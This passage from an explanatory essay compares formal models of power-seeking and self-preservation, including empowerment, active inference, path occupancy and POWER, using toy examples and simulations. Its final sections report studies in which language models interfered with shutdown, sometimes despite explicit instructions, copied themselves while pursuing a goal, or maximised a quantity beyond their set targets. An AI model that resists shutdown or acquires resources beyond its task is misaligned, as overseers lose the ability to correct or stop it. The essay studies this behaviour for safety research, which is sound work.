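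Hayashi and Takahashi are right that an agent with an added reward for empowerment would prefer the region with more control if two regions were otherwise equally rewarding. But their term isn't such a reward, so their argument doesn't show that reward maximisation and empowerment maximisation are the same, or that a universal agent would seek power without some other reason to do so.

### A larger room without control

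In the original three-door example, the room with the most possible outcomes also gives the agent the most control. We can separate these two properties by making the large room noisy. The agent still ends up in outcome 4, 5 or 6, but each is equally likely whatever the agent does. The small room works as before.

The results in the noisy room still have log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of uncertainty. Knowing the agent's action removes none of it, so the agent's empowerment there is 0 bits, the same as after shutdown. An empowerment maximiser therefore chooses the small room.

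Most expected utility maximisers also avoid the noisy room. If the six utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the noisy room is worth the average of three utilities, and the small room is worth the better of two. By the same reasoning as for a delayed large room, the share of maximisers that prefer the noisy room is the expected square of that average, or 1/4 + 1/36. This is about 28%, compared with the 60% that preferred the large room in the original example.

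Active inference gives a different answer. Suppose the agent has flat preferences, expects to move at random once it is in the small room, and is scored on risk alone. It still prefers the noisy room, and its scores are exactly what they would be if it moved at random in the original large room:

| Model | Shutdown | Small room | Noisy room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximisers: share choosing each door | 28% | 56% | 17% |
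| Turner's satisficers with a threshold of 0.5: share choosing each door | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Empowerment (higher is better) | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Active inference: risk (lower is better) | 1.79 nats | 1.10 nats | 0.69 nats |

The satisficers' figures leave out the 1 in 16 that find no acceptable plan.

If the active inference agent instead plans its move in the small room, it predicts a single outcome there, which raises that room's risk to 1.79 nats and strengthens the agent's preference for the noisy room. It switches to the small room only if it has a definite preference among outcomes. For example, if it favours outcome 2 and is indifferent between the others, it switches once outcome 2 has a preferred probability above 3/8.

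The agent can't bring about anything in the noisy room, so choosing that room isn't power-seeking. In the original example, the agent using this form of active inference with flat preferences chose the large room for its variety, whereas the empowerment maximiser chose it for control. They agreed only because variety and control increased together, so their agreement is weak evidence that agents of both kinds seek power.

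The source of the noise also matters. Suppose door three always leads to the same state, but a faulty display there shows 4, 5 or 6 at random, and the agent's flat preferences concern what it sees. Expected free energy now adds an ambiguity penalty of ln 3, or 1.10 nats, which Kuhn's limited maximiser doesn't pay:

| Objective (lower is better) | Shutdown | Small room | Room with the faulty display |
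|---|---|---|---|
| Expected free energy | 1.79 | 1.10 | 1.79 |
| Kuhn's limited maximiser | 1.79 | 1.10 | 0.69 |

The active inference agent takes the small room, as the empowerment maximiser would, while the limited maximiser takes the room with the faulty display. The two objectives differ by a single term, which is enough to change the agent's choice.

Expected utility and empowerment make more similar predictions. In the noisy room, POWER and empowerment both fall to the same level as after shutdown. Their agreement adds little independent evidence, because both measures depend only on what the agent can still choose.

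Maximisers and empowerment maximisers can still disagree when the agent has only partial control. Suppose the agent's choice in the large room works with probability r, and otherwise one of the three outcomes occurs at random. Most maximisers prefer the large room once r exceeds about 74%, but empowerment maximisers prefer it only above about 84%. When r is 80%, 52% of maximisers prefer the large room, while every empowerment maximiser chooses the small one.

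When only the large room is noisy, the models still favour self-preservation. The agent can still choose its outcome in the small room, so the empowerment maximiser and the active inference agent with flat preferences both avoid shutdown, as do 72% of utility maximisers. If chance also picks the outcome in the small room, the models no longer agree. The empowerment maximiser has no preference between the doors, while the active inference agent with flat preferences still takes the large room. Shutdown becomes the most common choice among utility maximisers with independent, normally distributed utilities.

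## What do simulations and trained systems show?

The agents in the three-door example make two moves and never run out of energy. In longer simulations, where agents must find food or keep their balance, empowerment and active inference agents often behave alike. Agents that maximise path occupancy also avoid death but behave very differently. The objective of a simulated agent is known, but that of a trained language model isn't, so the same behaviour in a language model can have several explanations.

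### Path occupancy

In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2022), Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues propose that agents aim to do as many different things as possible for as long as possible. At each step the agent receives a reward of −ln π, where π is the probability with which it chose its action, so less likely actions are rewarded more. An agent that chooses evenly among nine moves receives ln 9, or 2.20 nats, per step, while one that always makes the same move receives nothing. A second term, weighted by β, can reward unpredictable changes of state in the same way. The agent sums these rewards over the future, with a discount factor γ.

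A dead agent's only action is to stay dead, so it earns nothing. Food has no value in itself, but eating lets an agent keep moving.

In the three-door example with β at 0, the agent's expected return is 0 behind door one, ln 2 in the small room and ln 3 in the large room. Its best policy is to choose at random, with probabilities that approach 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 as γ approaches 1. The agent has no goal, but these probabilities match the shares of maximisers with random goals that choose each door. Its aversion to shutdown is weak here because every door leaves it with at most one more choice.

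The aversion becomes much stronger if the agent can keep choosing among a room's options forever. If γ is 0.9, it picks the three doors with probabilities in the ratio 1 to 2⁹ to 3⁹, so it enters the large room 97% of the time and shuts down about once in 20,000 tries.

This survival behavior depends on rewarding the number of available actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also consider an agent that gets more reward the more evenly it chooses among its available actions. A dead agent with one action then scores as well as a living agent that chooses evenly among nine, and the best policy is a random walk that does nothing to avoid death.

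### Agents that must eat and balance

In one simulation by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, agents moved around a grid of four rooms, each with food in a corner. Every step used a unit of energy, and an agent with none left could no longer move. The path-occupancy agent explored all four rooms but headed straight for food when its energy was low. An agent rewarded for eating, with enough randomness added to give it the same average lifespan, mostly stayed near one food source. An agent that moved at random soon starved.

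Path occupancy was then compared with empowerment and active inference in a grid world and in a task where a moving cart has to balance a pole. The cart task ended if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the edge of its track.

| Agent | Grid world | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|
| Path occupancy | Roams widely and returns for food | Swings the pole from side to side |
| Empowerment | Alternates between the middle of a room and the food | Keeps the pole close to upright |
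| Active inference | Visits a small part of the grid | Avoids large angles |

The empowerment agent can reach the most places in five steps from the middle of a room. An upright pole similarly keeps more states within reach, because a small push can send it either way. *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* (Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz, 2023) likewise found that empowerment and active inference agents kept to a small set of states and actions.

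All three agents had reason to avoid the end of the run, partly because of how the simulations represented it. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic world, their active inference agent is equivalent to a maximiser that earns 1 for every step it is alive and 0 once it is dead. Ring and Orseau's survival agent had almost the same objective. The active inference agent's preferences already favoured being alive, so its survival adds little independent evidence for self-preservation.

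Path occupancy can also lead an agent to take risks or give up control. In a room where every move had a random result, agents with a positive β could linger for the variety. More patient agents spent less time there, because they couldn't reliably get food. In another simulation, an agent could open or close a fence that confined a pet. The agent left the fence open about half the time with β at 0 and almost always with β at 1, because the pet's movements then counted towards the variety of states.

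### The price of dying

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* repeats the comparison in a world where agents can't always tell whether there is food. Two food sources lie in opposite corners of a 5 × 5 grid. Food appears and disappears at random, and an agent must visit a source to learn whether it has any. An agent can store up to 30 units of energy, uses one per step and gains 15 from a meal.

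The active inference agent had no preference among living states and a strong preference against running out of energy. A separate setting determined how consistently it chose the best-scoring action. At the lowest value tested, it explored most of the grid and survived for 539 steps on average. At the highest, it survived for 4,883 steps but spent nearly all of them at one food source:

| Agent | Time spent on a food source | Trips between sources per 1,000 steps |
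|---|---|---|
| Path occupancy | 26% | 13.3 |
| Active inference, with a similar lifespan | 41% | 3.8 |
| Active inference, at the most consistent setting | 99.8% | Almost none |

The empowerment agent also settled near one source. It looked only five steps ahead, and the other source was eight moves away, so this result is weak evidence about how an empowerment maximiser with a longer horizon would treat resources.

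None of these agents gathered as much food as possible. Each could store only a limited amount of energy, so a full agent gained nothing from another meal. The path-occupancy agent used its surplus energy to travel, while the most consistent active inference agent avoided travelling.

The simulation also shows how much self-preservation can depend on one number. The designers have to specify the total expected free energy of being dead, which acts as a penalty for dying. When this penalty is 0, death is as acceptable as any living state. Agents that chose fairly randomly then scored being nearly dead as better than being full of energy, so their objective rewarded starvation. This is probably because a living agent keeps incurring a penalty for ambiguous observations, while a dead one incurs no further penalties.

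A penalty of about 1,382 for dying would match a preferred probability of one in a million for having no energy. At that penalty, the agents became very cautious and lived much longer. The main experiments used a penalty of 100, which corresponds to a preference of 0.37 on a scale where any living state counts as 1. Agents that almost always chose the best action behaved much the same at all three penalties. How randomly agents choose actions can therefore determine whether a badly chosen penalty matters.

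### Measuring POWER in a maze

Turner and colleagues defined POWER for an agent acting alone. Edouard Harris computed it for agents in small mazes by sampling many random reward functions and finding the best policy for each. Harris reports that short-sighted agents had the most POWER at nearby junctions, while far-sighted agents had the most near the centre of the maze. Fewer places offered high POWER as agents became more far-sighted.

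This could lead agents with different goals to compete for the same places. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) tested the idea with two agents in a maze of 31 squares. The first agent, representing a human, learned the best policy for each of its possible goals. The second, representing a powerful AI system, then learned to do as well as it could against those policies, which were held fixed. The two agents' goals were statistically independent.

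For each of the 961 combinations of positions, they calculated both agents' POWER. A negative correlation means that positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other:

| Discount factor γ | Agents can share a square | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking reduced conflict between short-sighted agents, because both did better by keeping apart, but increased it between far-sighted agents. The second agent had the most POWER where it could trap the first in a dead-end corridor, an advantage that appeared quite abruptly once γ rose above about 0.9.

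Harris calls the results direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence. They show that agents with independent goals can still conflict over means, but the set-up makes conflict likely. Each agent's rewards depend on the positions of both agents, so the second agent can spoil the first agent's plans just by moving, even when they can share a square. The first agent also can't adapt. Two people with unrelated goals may care much less about where the other stands, and can change their plans when they get in each other's way.

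### From optimal policies to trained agents

Harris's agents optimise the goals he gives them, whereas a trained agent may learn a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) extend Turner and Tadepalli's theorem to this case in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They consider the set of all reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, which they call the training-compatible goal set.

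In the video game CoinRun, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour fitted both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then suppose that an agent enters a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. The agent saw none of the states ahead during training, so rearranging their rewards doesn't change how well the goal fits the training data. If the agent can keep returning to n of these states and is patient enough, at least n goals avoid shutdown for each one that favours it. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each group of rearrangements therefore avoid shutdown.

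The three-door example has five outcomes in its rooms, so n is 5 and the guaranteed share is 5/6. The real share could be far higher, because Krakovna and Kramar count the reward for shutdown only once, while an agent that stays in another state collects that state's reward at every step. If γ is 0.9 and the six rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown is best for one goal in 600,000. In Turner and colleagues' model, where the agent also collects the shutdown reward at every step, shutdown is best for one goal in six.

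The result has several other conditions:

- The agent learns a goal, and training picks it uniformly at random from the compatible set.
- Rewards are never negative.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- The agent can't get back to any state it saw in training.

The random choice of goal is the hardest condition to accept. CoinRun shows that an agent can learn an unintended goal, but it also suggests that training doesn't produce goals at random. If the rewards for unfamiliar levels had been random, the agent would have had no reason to run to the end of them. Instead, it applied a simple rule from the levels it knew. An agent that had learned to stop whenever asked might also apply that rule in unfamiliar situations.

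Tarsney argues that results requiring substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to instrumental convergence. Krakovna and Kramar call for research into how likely the assumptions of their theorem are to hold. We can therefore use the theorem to identify what to look for in a trained system, but not to estimate how often trained systems resist shutdown.

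### How to tell the models apart

Because different objectives can lead to the same behaviour, researchers need to change one part of a test at a time:

| Model | What to change | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Give the system a goal that shutdown serves best | It accepts shutdown |
| Satisficing | Let the system reach its set level | It can stop gathering resources |
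| Empowerment | Take away the task | It keeps seeking options |
| Active inference | Change what the system has learned to expect, but keep its task the same | Its behaviour follows the new expectation |

A maximiser with capped utility may keep gathering resources after it reaches its target. The last prediction applies only to versions of active inference that have no separate preference distribution.

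We could also watch what a system does with its power. In a reply to a reader, Harris suggested that a paperclip maximiser would first accumulate POWER and then spend it all. An empowerment maximiser would never choose to end this way.

*Active Inference* gives a small example in which an agent's empowerment rises and then falls. Its maze resembles Kuhn's, with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other, and the agent can go left, go right or check a cue. At the start, the agent's empowerment is 1 bit, because left and right have equally uncertain results and so count as one option. After it checks the cue, all three actions have different, predictable results, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. It then goes to the cheese, which it can't leave, so its empowerment falls to 0.

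The paper uses these values to distinguish low, intermediate and high agency. But the same agent passes through all three levels in two moves, so the values describe its position better than what kind of agent it is. The values also depend on the agent's sensors. In a standard software version of the maze, the agent observes its position separately, every action has a distinguishable result, and empowerment is at its maximum from the start. Someone measuring a real system's empowerment would therefore need to track it over time and justify which observations they used.

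### Language models and shutdown

Language models may resist being switched off for reasons that none of the four formal models covers. They are trained on human writing, including stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, so they may imitate this behaviour even when it serves no goal of theirs. They may also give priority to the wrong instruction when they have several.

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) tested models for instrumental behaviour by giving them tasks in which it might appear. In some cases, a model told to make money also tried to copy itself. We would expect this from a maximiser, but also from a model trained on text about maximisers. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could keep the goal the same and remove any detail that resembles a familiar story.

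Shutdown tests give clearer evidence because they record what a model does to a working computer system. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. In an early set of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown 79 times. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it still prevented it 7 times.

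Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), two Google DeepMind researchers, suspected that the models were confused about their priorities. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they repeated the test with instructions stating that shutdown took precedence over finishing the problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini then complied every time. This is strong evidence against a fixed drive to survive in those models, at least in this test. An empowerment maximiser would have had the same reason to avoid shutdown under either set of instructions. A maximiser that valued following instructions would have changed its behaviour, and so would a model that had misread the original instructions.

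Confusion doesn't explain every result. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) ran Palisade's tests on more models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. In some conditions, a model interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. The rates varied with how strong and clear the instruction was, and with how much the wording suggested that the model's survival was at stake. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

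Several explanations fit these results. The models may have interfered with shutdown because they valued finishing the task, as Bostrom's argument for survival would predict. Or training that rewards completed tasks may have taught them to get past obstacles, without any plan to survive. The effect of wording about survival is consistent with either imitation or a real preference that the wording triggers. Researchers could test the first explanation by announcing the shutdown only after the model finishes the last problem. A model that stayed on just to finish its work would then have no reason to interfere, whereas one that valued its own survival still would.

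### Do language models stop at a set point?

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas et al., 2025) tested language models on simple text versions of homeostatic tasks and on others that required them to balance several aims over many steps.

The models often began well, which suggests that they understood the targets. In some runs, they behaved well until the end. In others, they later began to ignore the targets and increase a quantity without limit, or pursued one aim and neglected the rest. They usually didn't recover after that.

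In these runs, the models overshot the target even though doing so lowered their score. This fits neither a satisficer, which would stop when it had enough, nor a maximiser of the stated score. Pihlakas and colleagues suggest that the models have an underlying bias towards unlimited maximisation of a single aim. They argue that the models didn't merely become incoherent, since the failures followed a consistent pattern.

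Imitation could produce a similar pattern. A language model's input includes its own earlier actions, so it may continue a rising sequence of numbers because the sequence has been rising. Researchers could test this by replacing the record of past actions with a summary of the current state. If the model then returned to the target, imitation would be the more likely cause, but if it kept increasing the quantity, a bias towards maximisation would become more plausible.
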